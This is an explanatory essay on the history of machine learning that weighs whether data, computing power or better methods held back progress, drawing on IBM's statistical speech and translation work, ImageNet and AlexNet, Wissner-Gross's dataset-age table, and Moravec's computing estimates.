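# Would Modern Machine Learning Have Been Possible a Century Ago? Data, Algorithms and Computing Power in AI Progress

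## What the claim says and what machine learning needs

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill from examples, without a person writing out the rules. Language models, speech recognition and image recognition all work this way. Their best-known successes date from after 2010, but much of the mathematics they use is far older. In *Why Machines Learn*, the science writer Ananthaswamy (2024) lists school algebra, calculus, Bayes's theorem, the bell curve and linear algebra as part of this mathematics, and says some of the basics were in place by the mid-1850s. Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, told Ananthaswamy that the first deep learning papers he read as a student perplexed him because the mathematics was so much simpler than in his coursework.

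Some researchers think machine learning came so late because its methods couldn't work until there was enough data, meaning large collections of text, images and recordings to learn from. If they are right, someone in 1926 with the right data could perhaps have made much of the same progress. Others think the missing thing was computing power, ideas, or a way of doing research. These explanations are easier to judge with an example of a learning system small enough to work through by hand.

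### A system with two parameters

*Linear regression*, a lesson from Google's machine learning course, uses seven cars. The lightest weighs 2,370 pounds and goes 24 miles on a gallon of fuel; the heaviest weighs 4,420 pounds and goes 14. The task is to predict miles per gallon from x, the car's weight in thousands of pounds, with a straight line:

prediction = w · x + b

The formula is the *model*. The two adjustable numbers, w and b, are its *parameters*, and the seven cars are its *training data*. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts the data, here as the average of the squared errors.

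Training begins with w and b both at zero, so the model predicts zero miles per gallon for every car, and the loss is 303.71. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. For w, that rate is the average of 2 × error × x, or −119.7. For b, it is the average of 2 × error, or −34.3. Both rates are negative, so raising either parameter a little lowers the loss. *Gradient descent* moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, here by 0.01 times the rate. That puts w at 1.20 and b at 0.34, and the loss drops to 170.84. After four more rounds it is 42.17.

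After that, progress is slow. The best line for these seven cars has w at about −4.57, b at about 33.6 and a loss of 1.47, so each extra thousand pounds lowers fuel economy by about four and a half miles per gallon. Five steps in, w is still +3.40, which would mean that heavier cars go further on a gallon. At this step size, w takes more than a thousand steps to turn negative, and the loss takes about five thousand to come within 0.1 of its minimum. Each step takes roughly fifty additions and multiplications, so the whole fit takes about a quarter of a million. That total is the *compute*, the amount of arithmetic used in training, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

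The *method*, or algorithm, is the procedure that turns data into a trained model, including the form of the model and the way its numbers change. Gradient descent is not the only choice for a straight line. The least-squares formula, which dates from 1805, gives the best w and b directly, in about fifty operations. A better method here saves a factor of several thousand in arithmetic. (Researchers now express savings of this kind as a compute-equivalent gain: how many times less compute the improved method needs for the same result.)

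More computation cannot easily make up for missing data. Suppose the training data held only two of the cars, one of 3,430 pounds at 16 miles per gallon and one of 3,500 pounds at 18. A line passes through both, with a loss of zero. But it predicts 44 miles per gallon for the 4,420-pound car that gets 14, and further arithmetic on the same two cars will not correct the error.

### From the line to a neural network

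An artificial neuron does the same sum with more inputs, each with its own parameter, usually called a weight. It then passes the result through a fixed curve, the *non-linearity*. A neural network arranges neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the curve, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) identifies two lasting principles of neural networks: the alternation of linear and non-linear steps, and the use of the chain rule to adjust all the parameters at once.

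The chain rule of calculus finds the rate of change of a function inside a function by multiplying the two functions' rates of change. *Backpropagation* applies it backwards through the network. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how the algorithm works out the rates for the last layer, uses them to compute those for the layer before, and continues back to the first. Training then adjusts every parameter slightly and repeats the cycle over thousands or even trillions of examples. The loss for a straight line has a single lowest point, like a bowl, and gradient descent with small enough steps will reach it, but there is no such guarantee for a deep network.

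The other difference is size. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) contrasts the six free parameters Carl Friedrich Gauss used to fit orbits with the billions in a language model. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and that GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained on almost 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The largest training run on its chart in January 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 10²⁰ times the arithmetic of the seven cars.

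### Four claims that often travel together

The claim that "the methods are old and only the data is new" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The most modest claim, the *mathematics claim*, is that the mathematics of machine learning existed by 1926. Dated publications can settle it once we specify which pieces of mathematics count. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) dates the chain rule to 1676 and the first neural networks to around 1800, reasoning that least squares is mathematically identical to a linear network. But Schmidhuber also insists that backpropagation is more than the chain rule, and dates its publication to 1970. Geoffrey Hinton, whose 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known, draws a similar distinction, saying in *Geoffrey Hinton interview*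 that using the chain rule to get derivatives "was not a novel idea".

The *feasibility claim* is that people could have put the methods to use in 1926. That requires much more than a published formula. It requires a task, enough examples in usable form, a calculation that the clerks and machines of the day could finish, and a result worth the effort. It also requires someone who recognizes the method's value, which people can miss. In the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton recounts that Paul Werbos published probably the first proper version of backpropagation in a 1974 thesis. Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams reinvented it in 1981 without knowing of Werbos's work, but dropped it after it did poorly on the first problem they tried. Hinton returned to it in 1985 and found that it worked pretty well.

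Another claim, the *waiting claim*, is that researchers invented the methods decades before they succeeded, and that the methods went unused for lack of data. Alexander Wissner-Gross argues this in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, reporting that when a set of famous results were achieved, the key algorithms were on average about eighteen years old and the key datasets less than three. These dates alone cannot show that a lack of data caused the delay, because computers also improved during those eighteen years. The claim also doesn't extend back to 1926, since an algorithm that was eighteen years old in 2014 dates from the 1990s.

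The *present-day claim* is that data explains most of the current progress in AI. Jack Morris, in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, argues that the mechanisms behind four recent breakthroughs existed in the 1990s, "if not before", and that each breakthrough opened up a new source of data. Testing the claim on current systems requires training older and newer methods on both older and newer data and comparing the results. It also requires agreement on what counts as data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains to techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting the model use more computing power on each answer. Morris counts one such advance, the training of "reasoning" models against programs that check their answers, as an advance in data because he treats the checking program as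 a new data source. Someone who counts it as an advance in method will reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

A person could accept both the mathematics claim and the present-day claim and still think that machine learning in 1926 was hopeless.

### Finding the missing input

A *bottleneck* is an input that, if increased while the others stayed fixed, would have made the advance possible. In the car example, predictions from two cars are useless even with unlimited arithmetic, and adding five more cars fixes them, so data was the bottleneck. With all seven cars but only enough arithmetic for five steps of gradient descent, another hundred cars would hardly help. Either more arithmetic or the least-squares formula would be enough, so neither compute nor method is the only bottleneck. With two cars and five steps, gradient descent needs both more data and more compute to produce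 a good line.

Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. Our World in Data reports that the largest public datasets are about ten times bigger than what most AI models use, and that the models cannot yet use the rest because they lack the compute and parameters. By the test, more text of that sort would not have helped those models. Morris cites an experiment in which researchers spent about a year reworking a different network design until it roughly matched the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, when both were trained on the same data. Morris infers that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any method can learn from it. The result suggests that the transformer was replaceable. It is weaker evidence that methods matter little, because it compares two well-tuned modern designs on modern computers, after hundreds of adjustments to one of them.

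People often ask a further question: what share of the progress is due to data, and what share to compute or better methods? When inputs multiply each other's effect, that question has no single answer. Let performance equal data × compute, start both at 1, and raise both to 10:

- Data first: 1 × 1 = 1, then 10 × 1 = 10, then 10 × 10 = 100. Data adds 9 and compute adds 90.
- Compute first: 1 × 1 = 1, then 1 × 10 = 10, then 10 × 10 = 100. Compute adds 9 and data adds 90.

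If data and another input each multiply performance by ten, data gets 9% of the credit for the total gain when it increases first and 91% when it increases second. Comparing factors avoids this problem, since each input's factor is ten in either order. But the problem returns whenever the factor for one input depends on the level of another, as when extra data is worthless below a certain amount of compute. A percentage therefore means little unless we also know what was held fixed, and at what level. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow, are one way to provide this information.

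### Hinton's diagnosis

The long slump in neural network research is a test case. Interest faded after the excitement of 1986, and *Dive into Deep Learning* describes research as languishing from about 1995 to 2005. Rival techniques such as support vector machines trained faster, gave predictable results and had better theory. Researchers commonly believed at the time that backpropagation could not make good use of many layers.

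Hinton later called that the wrong conclusion. In the slides of a 2015 talk, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, he gave four reasons why backpropagation failed in 1986. The labelled datasets (examples with the correct answer attached) were thousands of times too small, and the computers were millions of times too slow. Researchers had also set the starting weights "in a stupid way" and used the wrong type of non-linearity.

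The figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, an earlier set of course slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, puts computers at only thousands of times too slow and datasets at hundreds of times too small. The difference is probably due in part to dates, since the slides explain a failure in the 1990s, when computers were already much faster than in 1986. Neither set of figures is tied to a specific task, and a more ambitious task would make both the data and computing shortfalls bigger.

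Both faults of method weaken the signal that backpropagation sends to the early layers. Backpropagation multiplies one factor per layer, the weight times the slope of the curve. The S-shaped logistic curve then in use has a slope of at most 1/4. Along a chain of ten neurons with weights of 1, the signal that reaches the first layer is therefore at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about a millionth, of what it was at the end. Smaller starting weights shrink it further, so the early layers hardly learn. Hinton's replacement curve, y = max(0, x), has a slope of exactly 1 for any positive input, so it does not shrink the signal. It is also simpler than the logistic curve, and the equipment of 1986 could have run it.

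Training a network layer by layer on unlabelled data before running backpropagation gave it better starting weights, which could also make up for some of the missing labels. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton used this method on TIMIT, a standard speech test, and got 23.0% of the speech sounds wrong. The best earlier system got 24.4% wrong on the same test data, so the gain was modest. Hinton writes in his slides that such pre-training helps most when there are few labels compared with the number of parameters, and that the optimization works without it.

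Hinton did not rank the four reasons, and people who would accept all of them emphasize different ones. Wissner-Gross and Morris stress data. Danny Hillis, whose company Thinking Machines built a highly parallel computer with neural networks in mind, told Web of Stories that the machine was still "thousands of times too slow" for them and that computers needed another few decades to catch up. Hinton's own emphasis varied between talks. The abstract of another of his talks, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, gives scarce labels and the difficulty of optimizing the weights as reasons, but not slow computers.

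Hinton gives mixed support to the case that ideas were missing. He describes a 1995 bet between Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked so well, and Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using them. Hinton thinks both were wrong because the obstacle was "a practical limitation not a theoretical one", since computers and datasets were not big enough. That explanation fits the first half of his list better than the second. Bad starting weights and a badly chosen curve are also practical faults, but somebody had to notice them before they could be fixed, and a larger dataset or a faster machine does not remove them.

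## The case that data was missing

Hinton's 2015 list included a shortage of labelled examples. Speech researchers at IBM had met the same problem in the 1970s, when they had a method they believed in but almost no text to train it on. People who think data was the most important factor often start from that group's experience.

### Speech and translation at IBM

Most speech recognition projects of the time tried to give the computer explicit rules of grammar and meaning. The IBM group, led by the information theorist Fred Jelinek, treated recognition as a problem in probability. Given a recorded sound, its program looked for the sequence of words, w, with the largest value of

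P(w) × P(sound | w)

The first factor is the chance that somebody would say w at all, and the second is the chance that somebody saying w would make that sound. The first makes it possible to choose between sentences that sound alike. The formula applies Bayes's rule, which dates from the eighteenth century.

To estimate P(w), the group needed samples of English. The trigram model, a simple way to do this, counts sequences of three words. It estimates the chance that "minister" follows "the prime" by dividing the number of times "the prime minister" occurs in the text by the number of times "the prime" occurs. The arithmetic is easy, but there are many possible sequences. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion, and one of 5,000 words allows 125 billion. Most are nonsense, but a text of a million words will still lack many that make sense.

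In *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013), Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who both worked in the group, recall how hard it was to find natural English text with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. IBM's manuals used too many different words, and so did the Voice of America's broadcasts in Basic English, which officially has only 850 words. The group then hired typists to copy out children's books, but the resulting text of about a million words also had too large a vocabulary. The group finally got a million and a half words within the limit from a collection of US patents on lasers.

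English text was plentiful in those years, but very little of it was in a form a computer could read. "There's no data like more data," Mercer said of the group's effort to collect it. The group obtained 20 million words of Associated Press news, 60 million from a publisher of Braille books, and about 100 million words of testimony from the US government's antitrust case against IBM, which hundreds of keypunch operators had copied onto punched cards for the case. An oil company nervous about handing over whole documents supplied a sorted list of every eleven-word snippet in them, and the researchers pieced the documents back together.

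The group moved from speech to translation because of a dataset. A colleague, John Cocke, had learned from a stranger on a plane that the Canadian parliament kept its proceedings, the Hansards, in computer-readable English and French. When asked why the group had taken up translation, Mercer answered, "Probably because of the Hansards data."

The researchers matched English sentences to French ones by length, then estimated word translations from how often words appeared together in matched sentences. A toy version of their simplest model uses two sentence pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". The program starts with no information about meanings, so it splits one point for each French word equally between the two English words paired with it. "House" gets half a point for "la" and half for "maison", so each has a probability of 1/2 as its translation. "The"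 gets half a point for "la" from each pair, and half a point each for "maison" and "fleur". Dividing by its total of two points gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

The program then splits the credit again, this time in proportion to those probabilities. "Maison" is now twice as likely to come from "house" as from "the", so "house" gets two thirds of the credit, and the probability that it translates as "maison" rises from 0.50 to 0.57. It rises to 0.64 in the next round and approaches 1 with further rounds. The calculation uses no dictionary or grammar, and nobody on the IBM project could speak French.

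*A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) traces the general idea to a suggestion by Warren Weaver in 1949. In 1988, an anonymous reviewer of the group's first translation paper objected that the approach was "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950". Brown answered that a computer of about 1950 could store between 20 and 2,000 ten-digit numbers. So Weaver's idea was held back by a lack of computing power as well as a lack of text. Computing power was still an obstacle in IBM's work. The system needed ten minutes to translate a ten-word sentence, and one experimental language model took about a year of processor time.

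The communication scholar Xiaochang Li interviewed the IBM researchers, who attributed much of their success to having more computing power than anyone else. In *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* (Issues in Science and Technology), she gives even more weight to their access to more training data. However, according to a review by Green (2026), her book *Divination Engines* argues that IBM adopted techniques that needed large amounts of data before that data existed, partly to create demand for more powerful computers, and that the techniques then drove the search for data. If so, the shortage was real but depended on the choice of method, since someone writing grammar rules by hand had little use for a hundred million words of legal testimony.

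By the early 1990s, speech researchers had reached a consensus in favour of statistical methods, according to Church and Mercer (1993). Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the Linguistic Data Consortium started work in 1992 because researchers' limited access to shareable data was holding back language technology. Philip Resnik, a former intern with the IBM group, said it was "awfully depressing" to spend a year on an interesting idea and then find that doubling the training text brought a bigger improvement.

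### Simple methods with very large datasets

In 2009 *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira at Google, turned this experience into general advice. It argued that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" built on less data. The paper compared the Brown Corpus, a million words of English with hand-corrected grammatical labels, with word-sequence counts that Google had released in 2006. Those counts came from a trillion words of unfiltered web pages, full of fragments and spelling mistakes. The three researchers thought the millionfold increase in size outweighed the errors.

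They also explained why computers had made more striking progress on translating a speech than on labelling the nouns and verbs in it, even though translation is harder. People translate and transcribe every day for their own purposes, so many examples of the input paired with the desired output already exist. Hardly anyone routinely labels parts of speech, so researchers must hire skilled annotators, which is slow and expensive, and the annotators often disagree.

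The best evidence for this view is a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that fills a hole in a picture, left by removing an unwanted car for example, with material from other pictures. The results were poor when it had thousands of photographs to draw on, but good when it had millions. The algorithm stayed the same, so the comparison comes close to testing whether data was the bottleneck. It isn't a perfect test, because searching a thousand times as many photographs also takes more computing.

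The slogan about simple models compares a simple model that has more data with an elaborate one that has less, so it doesn't establish which would perform better on the same data. Halevy and colleagues themselves wrote that a trillion words could support a complete model of some tasks "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data". The models of the day counted sequences of up to five words, so they could not connect a verb to a subject ten words earlier. Green notes that neural networks have since overtaken this kind of language model.

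Efros prompted the equal-data comparison for one task, guessing where a photograph was taken. In a lecture reported in Mihai's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, he described a program that did this with the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar pictures in a large collection and copies their answer. Researchers at Google later got better results with a neural network, but they also used a larger dataset. Efros, who was reviewing their paper, asked them to try the nearest-neighbour method on the same data, and it did about as well. He added that neural networks can do many other things, and that his conclusion was about this setting.

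Efros thinks vision researchers undervalued data because of how they earned credit. They needed a new algorithm to publish a paper, and in any case "we prefer to credit our own cleverness". His example is face detection, where three algorithms reached roughly equal performance around the turn of the century, with fairly little processing power. Textbooks mention only the one by Paul Viola and Michael Jones. Efros attributes the breakthrough to the realization that the training set should include pictures without faces as well as pictures with them. This improved the data, but it was also an idea, and more pictures of faces alone would not have helped.

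### ImageNet and AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li met the same attitude when she set out to build a much larger collection of labelled images. As a doctoral student she had made Caltech 101, with 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had seen vision programs improve when they trained on it. In 2007, soon after arriving at Princeton, she decided to cover every kind of object people commonly encounter. According to Understanding AI, a mentor warned her that she had "taken this idea way too far".

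She took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, keeping about 22,000 countable nouns. She planned to find candidate pictures through web searches and pay students to check them, but she and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay, cut the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final set, making at least 42 million separate judgments.

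ImageNet attracted little notice when it came out in 2009, so Li's team turned part of it into an annual competition. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error rate, which is how often the right label was missing from a program's five best guesses. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines and were only slightly better than earlier work, and Li began to wonder whether the project had failed.

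In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. Yann LeCun had used this design to read handwritten digits about twenty years earlier. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in his 1998 document-reading network.

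*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* shows what each ingredient contributed. The images made it possible to train such a large network. Choosing one label out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels convey about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit for each of the network's 60 million parameters. The labels in Caltech 101 convey about 60,000 bits, which would be a thousandth of a bit per parameter. A network with too little data to constrain it fits its training images but fails on new ones, which is called overfitting. Even ImageNet was too small to prevent this, so the team made 2,048 variants of each picture by cropping and mirroring it. They wrote that without these variants they would have had to use a much smaller network.

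Training took five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs). According to Understanding AI, these chips were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. At one two-hundredth of the speed, the same run would have taken about three years.

Several newer techniques also mattered. The curve max(0, x), which Hinton had listed among the missing pieces, let a smaller test network reach a given training error six times faster than an older S-shaped curve. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step, reduced overfitting further but required about twice as many steps. Splitting a larger network across two chips and rescaling the neurons' outputs each lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points.

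Krizhevsky and colleagues, in an epilogue they added when the paper was republished, call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Their prologue is more balanced and, like Hinton's list, names both labelled data and computing power. The competition results also limit what data can explain. All the entrants had the same 1.2 million images, yet a single AlexNet got 18.2% wrong, while the runner-up, which combined several models, got 26.2% wrong. More data did help. A network first trained on all 15 million images then in ImageNet got 16.6% wrong, though it also had an extra layer. But that gain of 1.6 points is much smaller than AlexNet's 8-point lead over the runner-up.

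The bottleneck depends on the year. In 1998 LeCun lacked both the chips and the images for a network of AlexNet's size, and either one alone would have been of little use. By 2008 programmers could run general calculations on graphics chips and convolutional networks were two decades old, but no suitable set of labelled images existed. The case that data was the missing input is strongest for that year, although dropout, which AlexNet also used, had not yet been introduced. From 2010 the images were available to anyone who entered the ImageNet competition, but nobody entered a deep neural network in the first two years. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, describes AlexNet as the combination of neural networks, big data and GPU computing.

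### The ages of methods and datasets

In an essay for Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross tries to show that the pattern is general. He averages the ages of the algorithms and datasets behind six celebrated advances.

| Advance | Method | Age of method (years) | Dataset | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: human-level speech recognition | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
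| 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005: Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages | 0 |
| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and similar sites | 1 |
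| 2014: GoogLeNet classifies objects at near-human level | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet competition images | 4 |
| 2015: DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games at human level | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over fifty games | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The averages are right, since the method ages add up to 109 years and the dataset ages to 16. The oldest dataset, at six years, is younger than the youngest method, at ten. Wissner-Gross infers that important algorithms often stay "latent" in the literature until a large, good dataset is available. He suggests that prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

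All six cases are successes, however, and a fair test would also count the datasets that produced no breakthrough, or produced one only after a long delay. In 2011, ImageNet would have looked like a dataset that had produced none. Researchers also choose problems for which data has just become available, as the IBM group did with the Hansards. Brown said that if the data had been in Japanese they would have worked on Japanese, with much less success. This alone would produce short gaps between datasets and results. A defender can fairly reply that idle datasets refute nothing, because data may be necessary without being sufficient. But that reply gives up the claim that a new dataset will usually bring a breakthrough within three years, and the promised speed-up depends on that claim.

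The dates are open to dispute as well. Wissner-Gross dates methods from an early publication and datasets from a recent edition. Watson's documents count as one year old because they had been updated the year before, although Wikipedia was then ten years old and Project Gutenberg forty. The hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a chain of unseen states, counts as ten years old in 1994, but IBM was using it in the 1970s. In 2005 the translation method was 17 years old if dated from IBM's 1988 paper, 56 if dated from Weaver, and two if dated from the procedure Franz Och published in 2003 for tuning such systems directly to a translation score, which much of the field then adopted. Earlier dates for the methods help Wissner-Gross's case, but dating them from the version that worked can remove the gap.

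This matters because, by his own description, every system except Deep Blue used a variant of the old method. The changes contributed a good deal to AlexNet, GoogLeNet's predecessor, whose makers wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older curves. Between AlexNet in 2012 and GoogLeNet in 2014 the competition images were essentially the same, so new data cannot explain the improvement. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the progress up to 2015 to better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances". The best reply is that such changes come quickly once a dataset gives people a reason to look for them. Neural networks did take over image recognition within a few years of ImageNet's release, after a long period out of favour. But some of the changes, including max(0, x), were not made for ImageNet.

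Computers are a harder problem for the argument. According to Mercer, the price of computing fell by 35 to 40% a year over several decades. At that rate, a calculation becomes between about 2,300 and 9,800 times cheaper in 18 years. Wissner-Gross might answer that computing became only three or four times cheaper in the average 2.7 years between a dataset and the advance, so the dataset looks like the last piece to arrive. But datasets also depend on hardware, and there was little reason to gather 1.8 trillion tokens before anyone could store and count them. He also describes the old algorithms as "optimized for the available hardware of the day", which suggests that hardware deserves part of the credit.

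Two of the six datasets are not training data in the usual sense. Deep Blue chose its moves mainly by searching ahead through possible continuations, with the archive of grandmaster games as an aid. The Arcade Learning Environment is a set of playable games. DeepMind's program produced its own examples by playing them, so the amount of data depended on how much computing power the company chose to use. One can reply that somebody still had to assemble the games, and that without them the program would have had nothing to learn from. Without these two rows, the averages still differ widely, at 18 years for the methods and 2 for the datasets.

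The speech row has a different weakness. Wissner-Gross dates "human-level spontaneous speech recognition" to 1994, but a system trained on recordings of people reading newspaper articles aloud is poor evidence of how well computers handled spontaneous speech.

Wissner-Gross also wrote that the algorithms and hardware needed to pass standardized examinations, write long creative works or even pass the Turing test might already exist, with only the right datasets missing. Language models trained on huge collections of text later passed many examinations, which supports his emphasis on data. But they also used the transformer, which did not exist when he wrote, and far more computing power.

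### New sources of data for language models

Jack Morris's article for Freethink carries the argument into the period after 2012. Each of his four breakthroughs has a dataset or something like one attached:

- Deep neural networks, from 2012, learned from the labelled images of ImageNet.
- Transformers, from 2017, learned from the text of the web.
- Training on human feedback, from 2022, learned from people's judgments of which answers were better.
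- Reasoning models, from 2024, learned from checking programs, or "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers.

Morris traces the standard way of scoring a language model's predictions to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the kind of reinforcement learning behind the last two items to 1992. He suggests that without the transformer, researchers might have settled for LSTMs, the main older design for text, or found something else that could learn from the web. He still credits research with making models cheaper and faster, and names FlashAttention, a way of using a chip's memory better, as an advance that everyone now relies on.

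But most of these sources of data are older than the breakthroughs. Google was counting a trillion words of web text in 2006, eleven years before the transformer. Compilers have existed since the 1950s, decades before the learning method that Morris pairs with them. Human judges have always been available, but they could not usefully compare a model's answers until some model wrote answers worth comparing. In these cases the data existed before a method or machine that could use it, which is the reverse of the pattern in Wissner-Gross's table. Morris himself writes that transformers "unlocked" training on the internet, which suggests that the data was already there and was not the bottleneck.

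Morris can answer that use at scale is what matters, and that he dates each data source from its first use at scale. This is a reasonable way to describe the history, and it may be good advice about where to look next. He expects the next source to be video or robots. But he says Google will train on YouTube's videos once models are efficient enough or computers powerful enough, so using that data depends on better methods or more computing power.

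James Betker made a more radical version of the argument after almost a year of training models at OpenAI. Betker reported that models with different designs, trained on the same dataset for long enough, end up behaving in nearly the same way, and concluded that a model's behaviour is determined by "your dataset, nothing else". Beren Millidge has made a related argument about recent progress. Betker had trained many such models, and the observation fits the experiment Morris cites on a rival to the transformer. However, Betker limits it to models with "enough weights and training time". A laboratory that has both can treat the design as a detail and put its effort into the dataset, but LeCun's network in 1998 had only 60,000 weights.

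## The case that computing power was missing

For most of the history of neural networks, researchers could not meet Betker's condition of enough weights and enough training time. Peter Norvig, one of the three Google researchers who recommended simple models and huge datasets in 2009, had this problem as a student at Berkeley. In an interview that Liu (2024) quotes in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, Norvig recalls Hinton giving a talk there in about 1981. The students wrote their own neural network program and got it to learn two small problems. When they gave it a real problem, it ran overnight and through the next day without converging, and they gave up. Norvig thinks a modern computer would probably have needed five seconds. He names computing power as the biggest reason neural networks later worked, calls data "really important" too, and considers the changes of method small.

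People who take this view think neither more data nor better ideas would have helped much before computers made large amounts of arithmetic practical. Norvig's story is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it, since badly chosen starting weights can also stop a network from converging.

### Thirty years at one speed

Hans Moravec first argued that AI lacked computing power while he was building robots that could see. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated how far computers fell short of human eyesight. A simple operation such as sharpening a million-pixel picture would take his laboratory's PDP-10 computer 160 seconds. He reckoned that the human visual system applies about a thousand such operations to each picture and handles ten pictures a second, which made the PDP-10 1.6 million times too slow. He compared AI research to early aviation, writing that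 "with enough power anything will fly", because a strong engine would get even a clumsy design into the air and its builders could then improve it.

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of the field, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even on computers a billion times faster, and thought existing computers might be enough with the right programs. He also used Moravec's own figures to argue that if Moravec knew a brute-force method for seeing, he could have shown it working slowly on the PDP-10. At 160 seconds an operation, the machine could apply all thousand operations to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

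McCarthy was right that nobody had such a method. But a slow computer is much less useful for finding a method than for demonstrating a known one. At two days a picture, testing a hundred versions of a program on a hundred pictures each would take more than fifty years.

Two decades later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) could cite what programs had achieved on computers of different speeds, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

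| Speed (MIPS) | What a vision program can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a white line or spot in live video |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches, as smart bombs do |
| 100 | Follow a road |
| 1,000 | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The type of program that worked best changed as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from code carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs had too many parameters for a person to set, and learning set them better. Programs that read printed text followed this pattern. The good ones of the late 1980s ran at about 10 MIPS and used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and trainable ones appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS.

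According to Moravec, AI made so little progress before 1990 because the computers it used stopped getting faster. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. The early laboratories had some of the largest computers in existence. As funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, researchers bought cheaper machines of the same speed. A machine of that speed cost millions of dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 a few years later. After 1990 the power available to AI programs roughly doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognize speech and drive cars across the country.

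Chess was the exception. Computer companies wanted the publicity and had lent chess programmers their best machines since 1960. Chess programs improved from beginner to world champion between 1956 and 1997, including during the decades when the rest of AI made almost no progress. This is the closest thing in Moravec's essay to a controlled comparison, but computing power wasn't the only advantage chess had. Chess also has exact rules and an easy way to tell which of two programs is better, and its prestige attracted talented programmers.

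Moravec also forecast when computers would match the brain. He estimated that the retina's work takes 1,000 MIPS and multiplied by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. He expected the resulting 100 million MIPS to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. The estimate was rough, and Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his figure for the brain had risen a hundredfold since the 1970s. But if computing power doubles every year, that increase delays the date by only about seven years.

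The 2020s brought AI systems with broad abilities, as a forecast based on hardware alone had suggested. But Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, and learning takes far more arithmetic. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, a computer with that power would need about 16,000 years for a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest on Our World in Data's chart in January 2025. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the robots' own, but even a computer that powerful would need about 16 years.

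### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, draws a general lesson about methods from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers judge a method over a single project, during which their computing power hardly changes, so they do better by building human knowledge into the program. Over a somewhat longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it overtake those programs. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can keep benefiting from more computing.

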